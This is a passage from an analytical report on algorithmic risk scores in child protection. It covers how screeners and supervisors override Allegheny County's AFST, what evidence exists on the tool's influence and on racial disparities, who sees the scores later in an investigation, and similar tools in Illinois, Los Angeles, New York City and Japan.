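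Using a team adds viewpoints and makes it harder for one tired person to accept whatever is on the screen. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced disparities between groups of children more when larger teams used it. The main objection is the staff time required. Five people who spend 12 minutes on a report use an hour between them. Allegheny's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), so reviewing all of them this way would take about 15,000 hours, or roughly eight full-time jobs. That seems affordable for a large county, though it would delay decisions that a screener and supervisor can make the same day.

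Agencies must also decide whether to require a written reason for an override. A reason lets a reviewer check later whether the supervisor knew something that the formula left out. But if staff have to write only when they disagree, busy screeners may accept the preset to save time. Requiring one sentence for every decision would produce a better record without discouraging overrides.

### How often supervisors override the preset

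Three sources give override rates for the AFST, and all of these rates are for the "mandatory" label in the tool's first version. The earliest source is a 2018 paper by Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, *A Case Study of Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making in Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins.

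*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions up to December 2017 and found that staff investigated 66 percent of the reports marked mandatory and closed the other 34 percent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61 percent from December 2016 to November 2018, which implies that staff overrode 39 percent. The second override rate may be higher because supervisors became more willing to override the tool as they got used to it, or because the two sources counted different sets of reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, left out families who already had an open investigation.

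By any of these figures, supervisors approved closing at least a quarter of the reports that the software had marked for investigation, so staff were not simply accepting the preset.

Chouldechova and colleagues also asked screeners to rate each report's long-term risk and immediate threat to safety on a scale from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two ratings. Screeners' decisions followed this product more closely than they followed the AFST score. People usually act in line with ratings they have just given, which weakens this result as evidence that screeners decided independently of the score.

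A high override rate does not show that supervisors overrode the right reports, because they could have reached the same rate by closing a third of the reports at random. To test their judgment, a researcher would need cases in which the score was known to be wrong.

### When the software showed the wrong scores

A fault in the first version of the AFST made it possible to test how screeners respond to wrong scores. Some of the database searches that fed the tool wrongly returned zeros, so the formula left out some events in a family's past. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one but sometimes far off, and screeners didn't know. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool, and excluded reports that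 the law required the county to investigate.

Staff decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the scores on the screen. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 percent of the others. Some reports should have carried the mandatory label but showed a much lower score. Staff investigated these about as often as reports that did show the label, even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low.

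Investigators' later decisions support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Across most of the range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families who had correctly received the same scores. They corrected for inflated scores only near the top of the scale. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the software wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all reports marked mandatory.

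Out of every 100 families wrongly marked for investigation, staff still investigated 57. They would have investigated some of these families anyway, but the figures don't show how many. Staff were clearly better at finding children whose risk the software had underestimated than at sparing families whose risk it had overestimated. Allegheny's approval rule also favors investigation, because closing a report marked "investigate" takes more effort than adding an investigation.

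The episode may make the screeners look somewhat better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores later, when the county's records could have changed for reasons other than the fault. For example, an investigator might have identified a different adult as the alleged abuser. If investigations add information that raises a family's recalculated score, families whom staff chose to investigate will tend to have higher "correct" scores, and the staff's decisions will seem better informed than they were. The researchers expected such changes to matter much less than the fault. That is plausible, but any error of this kind would favor their conclusion.

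Screeners could catch errors in the score partly because they still had direct access to the records behind it, where they could find a past removal that the formula had missed. Most had also learned the job before the AFST existed. Neither condition is permanent. A county could decide that searching the records by hand is a waste of time once a score summarizes them, and hotline staff who leave are replaced by people who have never worked without a score.

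*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that, at one child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had screened reports before the agency had a tool. When families had the same score and similar circumstances, senior workers were also far more likely to investigate. Following the score more closely isn't necessarily a mistake, since experienced staff may have been too quick to investigate. But newer staff may be less likely to notice a faulty score.

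### What screeners said about later versions

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed Allegheny's screeners, who by then were probably using the second version or a later one. (Sources number the versions differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues date the third version to July 2019, while the ACLU auditors treated the model in use in July 2021 as an update of the second.)

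According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' account of the interviews, screeners used the details of an allegation to work out what was probably happening in a family, and this guided their decision to trust or overrule the score. This is consistent with the behavior De-Arteaga and colleagues had found in the first version.

The interviews also revealed weaknesses that don't appear in decision data. Screeners didn't know which records went into the score or how much weight each had. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see how the score would change, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the recommendation, and some were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. They also thought managers ignored their feedback.

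These complaints show how a screener could accept a score against her better judgment. If she thinks a visit is unnecessary but accepts "investigate" because it is less trouble, the record shows only that she agreed with the tool. The complaints do not show how often this happened.

In another 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions staff made with those the AFST would have produced alone, and interviewed staff about how they used the tool. They found a smaller gap between Black and white children when staff made the final decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people.

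Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. Before the Allegheny Family Screening Tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Afterward, the gap was about 3 points smaller. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied only the early period of the tool's first version, found a slight change in the same direction but considered it insignificant. Over the longer period, the overall gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly widened again, but the improvement lasted for high-scoring reports.

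The two comparisons are compatible. Screeners seem to have reduced a racial gap that the formula would have produced alone, and the formula seems to have reduced a gap in the screeners' decisions. If both results are right, removing either the screeners or the formula would widen the gap. But a smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, because a county could narrow it by investigating more white families without good reason.

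### What the Douglas County teams said in their meetings

Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts of staff making real decisions, which the Allegheny studies lacked. Douglas County agreed to videotape its screening meetings soon after it introduced the score. The researchers obtained usable recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Officials had randomly assigned only some of those teams to see scores.

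When a score agreed with the team's decision, someone noted that it made sense and the team moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's view. When the score disagreed, the team often looked for reasons it was wrong. Staff said that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it missed something important about the current situation.

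Many of these explanations were reasonable. The Douglas County tool, like Larimer's, doesn't use the current allegation, so staff were right that it could not reflect a new injury or a recent divorce. Other explanations were guesses. Teams assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although this tool did not use one. Some staff admitted they had not read the training materials.

A score changed the final decision in only two cases, and one worker said of a surprising score that it "doesn't really actually change my mind". In the first case, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse because it lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a member pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the second, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case.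 After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the two. Both teams moved toward doing more than they had first decided.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation. They found no significant relationship and take this as further evidence that scores rarely influenced the teams. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because their estimate is imprecise. A family scoring 10 points higher could have had anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. The test also can't separate the effect of seeing a score from everything else that affects a decision. If staff had never opened the tool but had relied heavily on family history, the scores and decisions would still have been related.

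The lack of any clear relationship suggests that the teams were probably judging the seriousness of what the caller had just described, rather than the family's long-term chance of removal. Screeners may be right to judge that, but if they do, a score that predicts removal over the next two years has little role in their decision.

The transcripts come from one county and an early period, and the staff knew researchers would watch the recordings. People on camera may discuss a case more thoroughly than usual and be slower to defer to a computer.

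### Independent judgment, or a tool that adds little

Frequent overrides may mean that staff are using the score well and rejecting it when they know better, or that they are making the decisions they would have made without it. The second possibility would reassure anyone who fears automated removals, but it would also mean that the county is paying for a tool with little effect.

The evidence suggests that the first version of Allegheny's tool, the AFST, changed screeners' decisions. Before the AFST, staff investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have carried the mandatory label. Afterward they investigated 71 percent and closed the other 29 percent despite the label. The increase began in the month the tool launched, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change in policy or in the calls that would explain it.

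In Douglas County, staff clearly used their own judgment, and the score had little influence. The results of the full randomized trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), agree with the transcripts. As Eiermann and colleagues summarize them, teams that could see scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but no less likely to close low-risk ones. Allegheny's preset and approval rule may explain much of the score's greater influence there. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the counties also differ in other ways, including the use of teams.

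Evidence from Larimer County makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. Grimon and Mills found that teams there chose different children to investigate when they had access to the score, and that these choices were better matched to later signs of harm. Yet the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, and they investigated about the same share of reports overall. A score can apparently influence a discussion even if no one decides to follow it. Counting the decisions that change immediately after a team opens the tool, as the Douglas County transcripts allow, would miss that kind of influence.

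Some evidence suggests that staff defer too much to the screening tool. *Routinized Deference*, an analysis of federal data from 2010 to 2023, compares counties before and after they adopted a tool. The number of investigations didn't rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15 percent. The proposed explanation is that hurried staff accept the tool's recommendation by default and spend less effort analyzing cases.

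That explanation goes well beyond the data. Federal records include the results of investigations but not how screeners made their decisions, and confirmed cases could have fallen for other reasons, such as stricter standards of proof. The data are also of little use for studying Allegheny, since they leave out Pennsylvania's general reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a change in the other direction for those reports. The share of all general reports that the county investigated without confirming anything fell from about 22 to 18 percent for white children and from about 25 to 20 percent for Black children.

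The evidence that people in Allegheny really check the score is good but old. The best of it ends in 2018 and covers staff who had learned the job without a score. Since then the county has replaced the formula, added a second preset and hired new people. The county says supervisors regularly override the presets, which is encouraging, but without current figures outsiders can't tell whether that means a third of the time or a twentieth.

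### What failure would look like in the records

A county can use data it already has to check whether supervisors are still exercising judgment. Suppose the software gives 200 reports the high-risk notice in one month. If supervisors overrode the high-risk preset as often as they did under the first version, they would close between 50 and 78 of them. If they close only 2, the human decision has probably become a formality. There could be another explanation, such as a more accurate formula, so a reviewer should read a sample of the reports before concluding anything. The sample should include reports in which the allegation was trivial or the agency had recently investigated the same complaint, because a thoughtful supervisor would be most likely to close those.

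Overrides that go almost entirely in one direction are a subtler warning sign. Suppose supervisors investigate 40 of the 150 low-risk reports but still close only 2 of the 200 high-risk ones. Their overall override rate would be 12 percent, which looks reasonable, but nearly all the overrides would add investigations. Staff have an obvious reason to favor investigating. If they close a high-risk report and the child is later badly hurt, anyone can see that they rejected the warning, whereas people outside the family rarely notice an unnecessary investigation. A county should therefore publish the override rate for each preset separately.

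Very frequent overrides can also signal failure. If supervisors close most high-risk reports, either the formula is flagging the wrong families or staff have stopped taking it seriously. Large differences in override rates between supervisors who handle similar reports would suggest that the outcome depends on who is on duty. If new staff almost never override the preset while experienced staff often do, the overall rate will fall as the experienced staff leave.

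The score's influence is harder to check on reports without a preset decision, because the screener has nothing to override. If a screener sees a 16 and recommends an investigation, the record doesn't show whether the score affected that recommendation. The simplest remedy is to have screeners enter a tentative decision before the software displays the score, as in Douglas County. This would let a county count how often the decision changed, in which direction and at which scores. The software should also save every run of the tool, since some screeners have run it more than once on the same report.

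The most direct way to test whether the supervisors who approve overrides still catch the tool's mistakes would be to repeat what De-Arteaga and colleagues did by accident. Every few months, the county could recalculate a sample of scores, find the ones that were wrong when staff saw them, and check what staff decided. Under the first version, staff were less likely to investigate a report when the mandatory label was wrong. If that difference has disappeared, the supervisors are no longer catching the mistakes.

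## The investigation, and who is kept from seeing the score

An investigator is the first person in the process to meet the family, and in Allegheny County she is supposed to do so without knowing the score. The county bases its claim that the AFST does not affect removals on this rule. How much protection the rule offers depends on what the investigator has to decide and whether the score can influence her without her seeing it.

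### Danger now and harm later

Investigators usually make a safety assessment, which is a judgment of whether the child is in danger now, and a risk assessment, which is a judgment of whether someone is likely to harm the child in the coming months or years. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, investigators have 60 days to fill in the forms for both, but they have to act the same day if they find a child in danger.

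For the risk assessment, many agencies use a checklist that staff fill in by hand. About two-thirds of states have adopted a version of one such checklist, Structured Decision Making, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. These checklists and the AFST both estimate long-term risk, but a screener can run the AFST before anyone visits the family.

A child can be safe now even when the long-term risk is high, and in danger when it is low, as in two of the invented reports from the screening stage. Suppose an investigator visits the mother whose sister reported drug use and whose family scored 19. The long-term risk is high because the agency removed an older child years ago. But the four-year-old is safe today, because the mother is sober, a grandmother lives with them, and the child is well fed and cheerful. Suppose another investigator finds the 13-year-old boy, who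 scored 3, outside in freezing weather while his stepfather refuses to open the door. He is in danger even though his family has almost no record.

Only immediate danger can justify an emergency removal. If harm is likely within the next two years, the agency has time to offer services or put its case to a judge before removing the child. Two-year predictions are also often wrong about individual children. About half of even the highest-scoring children stay out of foster care, so removing all of them at once would separate many families that would otherwise have stayed together.

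### Who has to agree to a removal

Louisiana's Department of Children and Family Services allows staff to remove a child only if the child is unsafe and no safety plan, whether voluntary or ordered by a court, could manage the danger (*Emergency Removal of Children*, 2022). A safety plan might require a violent partner to move out or a grandmother to stay in the house. Staff must consider what threatens the child, how vulnerable the child is and how well the caregivers can protect the child.

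A caseworker cannot decide alone to remove a child. She must consult her supervisor, and before deciding, the two should normally meet with the foster care unit and any other unit already working with the family. The agency encourages staff to include the parents but does not require it. Among other things, those at the meeting must consider why the abuse or neglect is worse for the child than separation from the family would be.

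If there is no time for a meeting, a phone call between the caseworker and the supervisor is enough. They then ask a judge for an immediate order, by phone if necessary, and file written allegations within 24 hours of the removal. Louisiana calls this an emergency removal even though a judge approves it first. The full meeting must still take place before the next court hearing and within five working days after the removal. It can lead the agency to ask for the child's return. If the judge refuses the order and the agency does not win an appeal, the caseworker must ask for a court-ordered safety plan instead.

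Even in an urgent case, a caseworker, a supervisor and a judge all have to agree before a child is removed. But usually only the caseworker has seen the home. Although the supervisor and the judge can question her closely, they may well repeat her mistake if she has misunderstood something.

Allegheny County also involves supervisors in removals. In *Scholl v. Pavilonis* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2025), two parents allege that a caseworker and her supervisor applied for an "Emergency Care Authorization" before officials took their two-day-old son into custody, while his mother was still in the hospital.

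Louisiana's test for removal concerns safety, but staff at the meeting must also review the risk assessment and the family's history with the agency. A risk score draws heavily on that history, so the people deciding on a removal can discuss many of the records behind the score even when the agency withholds it from them.

### What Allegheny's rule can prevent

In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that once the county has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any caseworker sees the AFST score. It concluded from this that the score does not affect findings of maltreatment, decisions to open a case or removals. Computer access records could confirm the first claim. The county did not explain whether its software blocks access or staff follow a rule.

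The wording also does not mention the high-risk notice that replaces the number. An investigator who saw that notice in the file would know that the family had scored at least 18, even if she never saw "the score".

The county's conclusion would not follow even if the rule worked perfectly, because the score can cause the investigation. Suppose a supervisor, because of the score of 19, sends an investigator to the mother whose sister called, and this time the investigator finds drugs within the child's reach. The agency can take that evidence to a judge, who may never learn that a score prompted the visit. The county intends the AFST to work this way, by directing investigators to the children who most need them. The rule can only stop the score from influencing an investigator's view of a family during the visit.

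Investigators can also guess whether a report was labeled high-risk. If 24 percent of reports qualify for the high-risk protocol, and staff investigate about 70 percent of those and 45 percent of all reports, then more than a third of the general reports that reach an investigator carry the label (0.24 × 0.70 ÷ 0.45 = 0.37). This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different versions of the tool. An investigator who knows how screening works could be fairly confident that a report carries the label if the allegation is minor and the family has a long record.

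Such a guess would tell her little that she couldn't learn from the family's file. But she might treat the guessed score as extra evidence and read an ambiguous scene, such as a bruise with a plausible explanation, as more worrying than it is. There is no direct evidence that this happens in Allegheny, but the county's rule could not prevent it.

### What happened in Colorado

Investigators in the Colorado trial had no access to the tool either, but they could find its scores more easily because screening teams usually typed them into their discussion notes. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that an investigator could have learned a score from those notes or by sitting on the team that discussed the family. They heard of no investigator who consulted a score when visiting a family. They also found no strong evidence that the tool changed investigators' behavior, and they conclude that the changes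 in screening decisions can explain the improvement in children's outcomes.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that some investigators saw the scores. An investigator who glanced at one might not mention it to a researcher, or even remember it. The trial was also too small to detect even large effects on removals. And the tool changed which families the teams chose to investigate, so a difference in investigators' decisions with and without it could come from the different mix of families as well as from a change in how investigators decided.

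One way around that problem would be to look only at reports that state law required the county to investigate, because the tool should not have changed which of those families received a visit. If investigators still rated the families as riskier, or removed more children, when a score was in the notes, that would suggest information about the score was reaching them. The sample might be small, but another county could build the same test into its own trial.

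Comparing investigators' risk ratings with the scores would be a misleading way to tell whether they had seen the scores. Investigators in the Colorado county gave higher ratings to children with higher scores, but they would probably have reached similar ratings without the score, since a family's history and current problems affect both the score and the rating.

### What parents, lawyers and judges can learn

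Allegheny County says publicly that its screeners run the AFST on general reports, so a parent's lawyer or a judge can usually work out that a score existed, but learning the score itself is much harder.

*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, an article in the American Bar Association's ABA Journal from the winter of 2023–24, reports that the ACLU knew of no agency that tells parents under investigation, or their lawyers, their score, according to Anjana Samant, a lawyer there. In the same article, Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, complained that agencies list the data they use but not how much each item counts. Allegheny did give the ACLU's auditors the weights for several versions of its tool, but a parent's lawyer would also need the family's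 own score and the records used to calculate it.

Court secrecy makes it difficult for anyone else to check. An earlier Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, found that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores. Family court hearings were closed and the records sealed, so the reporters could not identify firsthand any family the algorithm had recommended for mandatory investigation.

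Keeping the score from investigators and judges makes sense because they should base a removal on evidence about the family in front of them, but that reason does not apply to the parents. A parent who can't see the score can't point out that it counts someone else's jail booking or leaves out something it should include, as the first version did because of a fault. She also can't easily test a suspicion of discrimination.

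The county could reasonably object that if parents' lawyers could cite a low score in court, its own lawyers would want to cite the high ones, and judges would soon hear about scores in every case. One solution would be to give the parent's lawyer the score and its inputs on condition that neither side mentions them at a removal hearing. The lawyer could still file a discrimination complaint or ask the county to correct an error. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has called transparency the most important principle in introducing any technology, but it has committed to keeping the public informed about its algorithms, which doesn't require telling a family its score.

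### The Hackney family

The best-known case in which parents suspect the AFST is that of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, which the Associated Press reported in 2023. The most detailed chronology comes from the lawsuit they filed in 2024, as described in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024). CYF is the county's Office of Children, Youth and Families. The county has declined to comment on the suit, so this chronology is largely the parents' account.

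The Hackneys' daughter was seven months old in October 2021 when she began refusing her bottle. Her parents took her to a hospital on a pediatrician's advice. Doctors there diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition, and she needed a feeding tube. On November 8 the hospital moved her to a center for medically fragile children. Two days later, someone told the state hotline that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed food. A caseworker visited on November 15. On November 17 a supervisor applied for emergency custody, and the next day the county took the girl.

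According to AP, the parents fear that the tool discriminated against them because of their disabilities. Their strongest evidence is what they say a caseworker told them when they asked how they could get their daughter back: "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The ABA Journal got this account from Robin Frank, Andrew Hackney's lawyer, who was repeating what her clients had told her.

If the caseworker made the remark, either the county's rule failed or she was guessing. She might have seen the label, heard about it from a colleague or used "the machine" loosely. But by Frank's account she said it after the removal, so it can't show that anyone knew the score when they decided to take the girl. A later, more damning account on NCCPR's blog (2026) cites the family's lawyers as claiming that the caseworker gave the label as the reason for taking the child. The earlier account should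 be given more weight, because it quotes Frank directly and puts the remark in context.

Neither the family's score nor the type of report the hotline recorded is public. If it was an abuse report, the county had to investigate regardless of the score. Even if it was a general report, a screener who heard that a malnourished baby had needed a feeding tube would very probably have sent an investigator without a score.

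The Hackneys' claim of discrimination does not depend on the AFST, because county staff could have treated them unfairly over their disabilities without running it. The person who called the hotline mentioned the disabilities, and the supervisor mentioned them again in her application for custody. According to the lawsuit, a nurse also told the caseworker that she would not send the baby home with the family because "they all seem to have disabilities".

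The investigation may also have produced a damaging error. The caseworker wrote that the family fed the baby two or three times a day. Andrew Hackney says four adults took turns feeding her six to nine times a day, and the parents believe the caseworker misunderstood. Two days after those interviews, the supervisor wrote in her application that no adult in the home had recognized that the baby was getting too little food. The baby was malnourished, so the supervisor may have been right. But in February 2023, according to an Associated Press story carried by KTVZ, doctors diagnosed the girl with a disorder that can disrupt her sense of taste, and Frank said she still struggled to eat in foster care. This makes it less certain that the parents' care caused the malnutrition.

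In January 2024 a family court judge allowed the county to seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents, who later received legal custody. WPXI's *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF* reports that on March 31, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the parents' lawsuit. The county, three caseworkers and three supervisors had argued that the family could not sue them for their actions. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that the county discriminated. As the case proceeds, the family's lawyers may be able to demand the score and the record of who saw it, which could show whether the caseworker had any basis for the remark.

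### What a reviewer should ask for

Anyone who wants to check the county's claim should not have to wait for a lawsuit. Four kinds of record would answer most of the open questions:

- Access logs should show who opened each score or label, when, and in what job. A reviewer can compare those names with the caseworkers and supervisors who later handled the same family. Staff who cover shifts at the hotline and also investigate deserve particular attention, because they could see a score without breaking any rule.
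- The written rules on disclosure should cover the high-risk label as well as the number. They should specify what a caseworker may tell a parent, whether the county's own lawyers can see the score, and what the county will do if a parent's lawyer or a judge asks for it.
- Case notes may contain a score even if the software hides it. A reviewer should look at exactly what an investigator receives from the hotline, then search a sample of files for the tool's name, the phrase "high-risk protocol" and any number out of 20.
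- Training records should show what investigators, as well as screeners, learn about the tool. In 2024 the county said it planned a training module on the AFST for new staff. A reviewer should find out whether investigators take it, and whether anyone has told them what to do if they learn a family's score by accident.

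## Scores used after screening, closer to removal

Allegheny County runs its score before anyone visits the family and says it keeps the result from investigators. Other agencies have used scores during an open investigation, when staff may be deciding whether a child can stay at home. The three American tools compared here don't order removals, but each gives a prediction to someone who can directly influence the investigation.

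| Tool | What it picks out | Who sees the result | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois (ended 2017) | Children at risk of death or serious injury within two years | Caseworkers, although the developer recommended trained reviewers | An alert about the child |
| Risk Stratification Model, Los Angeles County | Investigations that would benefit from extra support | Supervisors | Closer supervision and earlier work with the family |
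| Severe harm score, New York City | Children at high risk of severe harm | Staff who review cases | A review of the case |

### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Eckerd Connects, a nonprofit that runs child welfare services, developed Rapid Safety Feedback in Hillsborough County, Florida. A model compares current cases with past ones in which a child died or suffered severe maltreatment. Experienced reviewers then examine the open investigations it selects and coach the staff handling them. According to The Chronicle of Social Change, a child welfare news site, Eckerd also used the tool to identify children who could return to their parents only under closer supervision.

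Illinois bought a version from Eckerd and a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, without competitive bidding. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's findings on how it worked. Each child named in a hotline report received a score from 1 to 100, which the state agency described as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. More than 4,100 children had a probability of 90 percent or higher, including 369, all under nine, with a probability of 100 percent. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

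If those figures had been true probabilities, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years, including all of the 369. Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of severe harm, not how likely the harm was. It said it had corrected the wording on the state's website, which it called confusing. A close match can still be very weak evidence that a child will be harmed, because many children who come to no serious harm may match just as closely.

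The tool also missed children who died. One was Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old girl found dead in April 2017 after the agency had investigated her family at least 10 times. In December 2017 the agency's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program. She told the Tribune that it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported.

A few missed deaths can't show that a model is useless, because even a good one misses some. Eckerd defended the tool mainly by saying that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analyzed over two years. This shows only that the tool gave few children its highest scores, not that it chose the right ones. A better test would be to calculate what share of the children who later died or were severely injured had scored 90 or more. Picking children at random would have flagged about 3 percent of them, so a tool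 that flagged 30 percent would have been useful even though it missed most of them.

Eckerd also blamed errors in the data that Illinois supplied, and said the state had acknowledged them. Those errors may explain some of the bad scores, but a model has to work with the records an agency keeps.

Showing the scores to caseworkers made the wording more dangerous, because a caseworker who reads that a child has a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury has a strong reason to remove the child that day. The news reports don't give the number of removals that followed an alert, so this danger is plausible but undocumented. Eckerd recommended that only experienced staff trained on the model see the scores, so that a reviewer could go back through a case with the caseworker.

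The evidence is better on whether the full process, with reviewers and coaching, protects children. *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022) evaluated a statewide program over several years. The researchers compared high-risk children whose investigations received the extra review with children who received the usual service, and checked whether severe maltreatment happened again within 12 months. The review did not reduce it. The odds ratio was 1.05, meaning the estimated odds were slightly higher with the review than without it.

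Florida, Oklahoma, Maine and Connecticut also adopted Rapid Safety Feedback, so the result may not apply to Illinois. The study was not a randomized trial, and the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers suggest that maltreatment months later may be too remote an outcome for a process meant to improve one investigation and its safety plan. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also a serious criticism of the tool, because the purpose of flagging these children was to prevent later harm. The result provides little evidence about the score's accuracy, since even a score that identified every child at risk would not help them if the coaching changed nothing.

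### Supervisors in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County gives its risk predictions to supervisors. Its child protection agency, the Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS), launched the Risk Stratification Model in August 2021 in three offices: Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs. The model is separate from AURA, an earlier prediction project that the county abandoned. According to *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (DCFS, 2022), the agency spent 18 months planning the launch and combined the model with extra support for investigations "where the stakes are high".

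The model uses a family's past contact with the child protection system and the current allegations to choose those investigations. Kalisher and Abendroth (2022) report in *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* that staff began to see a flag beside the chosen cases in the office's on-screen list of open investigations, and that supervisors received a new summary of data. Route Fifty's *Child abuse risk analysis tool flags families that need enhanced social services* (2022) explains that supervisors can read this information at the start of an investigation, which gives them more time to arrange services.

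Two of the researchers behind the Los Angeles model, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, also built Allegheny's tool. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) documents the model's methods and introduction. Allegheny withholds its score once an investigation begins, while Los Angeles shows its flag to the investigator's supervisor. The Los Angeles flag is closer to the removal decision because of how each county chose to use its tool.

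Los Angeles flags investigations for supervisors because they can't study every file closely. Los Angeles County DCFS (2022) reported that about 750 social workers completed 43,505 investigations in 2021, or roughly 58 each. A flag can direct a supervisor to a family with a long and complicated history before the investigator makes a mistake.

A supervisor who sees risk flags becomes a less independent check on the investigator. Suppose an investigator finds a bruise on a toddler's arm and proposes removal. A supervisor who knows only the facts of the visit might ask whether a doctor has seen the bruise. If she has already seen the case flagged as one of the office's most worrying, she may find the proposal more convincing than the bruise alone would justify. In a case without a flag, she may ask too few questions about a decision to leave a child at home. Allegheny's rule is meant to prevent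 both errors, but its supervisors also lose whatever help the score could give them during an investigation.

In August 2022, Los Angeles County DCFS had not decided whether to expand its pilot of the model. Its *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) describes Enhanced Referral Review, a process that began in July 2025 and that the agency calls a new use of the same model. The agency expanded the criteria for selecting cases in April 2026. An agency can therefore move a score closer to removal, or further away, without changing the formula, so a reviewer who approved the original pilot would have to check again who now sees the result and what they do with it.

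The county says the model has made children safer. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) reported encouraging results from the three offices. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that supports predictive analytics in child protection, links the model to reductions of 23 percent in deaths and near-deaths and about 20 percent in repeat reports.

These figures are promising but don't establish that the model caused the improvement. The pilot also introduced closer supervision, which might have helped on its own. Fewer repeat reports could mean that families were safer or that callers had become less willing to report. Deaths and near-deaths are a better measure of harm, but when cases are few, a small change can be a large percentage. A drop from 13 cases one year to 10 the next would be a 23 percent decline, yet it could easily be chance. Judging the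 23 percent figure requires the number of cases behind it and the results for similar offices that did not use the model.

### Choosing cases for review in New York City

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used a score to identify children at high risk of severe harm since 2018. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a critical magazine article, draws on a 2025 investigation by the news organization The Markup. The original model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The agency uses the score to decide which cases its staff should review first.

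Severe harm is a more direct target than removal, but the inputs raise the same objections as Allegheny's. These inputs include the mother's age, the family's neighborhood, whether a parent was abused as a child, and how the family manages its money. Past contact with the agency also counts, even if investigators found no abuse or neglect.

The agency's own technical audit found substantial variation between racial and ethnic groups. The agency attributes this partly to real differences between the groups, but, as in Allegheny, it's impossible to distinguish such differences from past bias using the agency's records alone.

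The agency's algorithms only prioritize cases, but that can affect whether a child is removed. Its argument that they need no public oversight because they do not make final decisions is therefore weak. A reviewer who examines an open investigation can notice a danger that the caseworker missed, and that may lead to a removal. The review may also reassure a caseworker who was about to remove a child unnecessarily. To judge the score's effect, the public would need to know how often reviews change the outcome, and in which direction.

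The score is now one of six algorithms. City law requires annual disclosures about them, but Defector found that these lacked detailed information on the training data and on how caseworkers use the results. Nobody outside the agency can judge how close to a removal decision the other five are used without knowing what each one predicts and who sees the result.

### Risk data and a new rule in Japan

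Data can also influence removals without individual children being scored. *AI Implementation Science for Social Issues* describes a project in one Japanese prefecture, where two children died from abuse in 2012. The following year, a researcher began collecting the risk assessments that child guidance centers (the local child protection offices) made when they received reports. The researcher analyzed them and gave the centers the results every three to six months.

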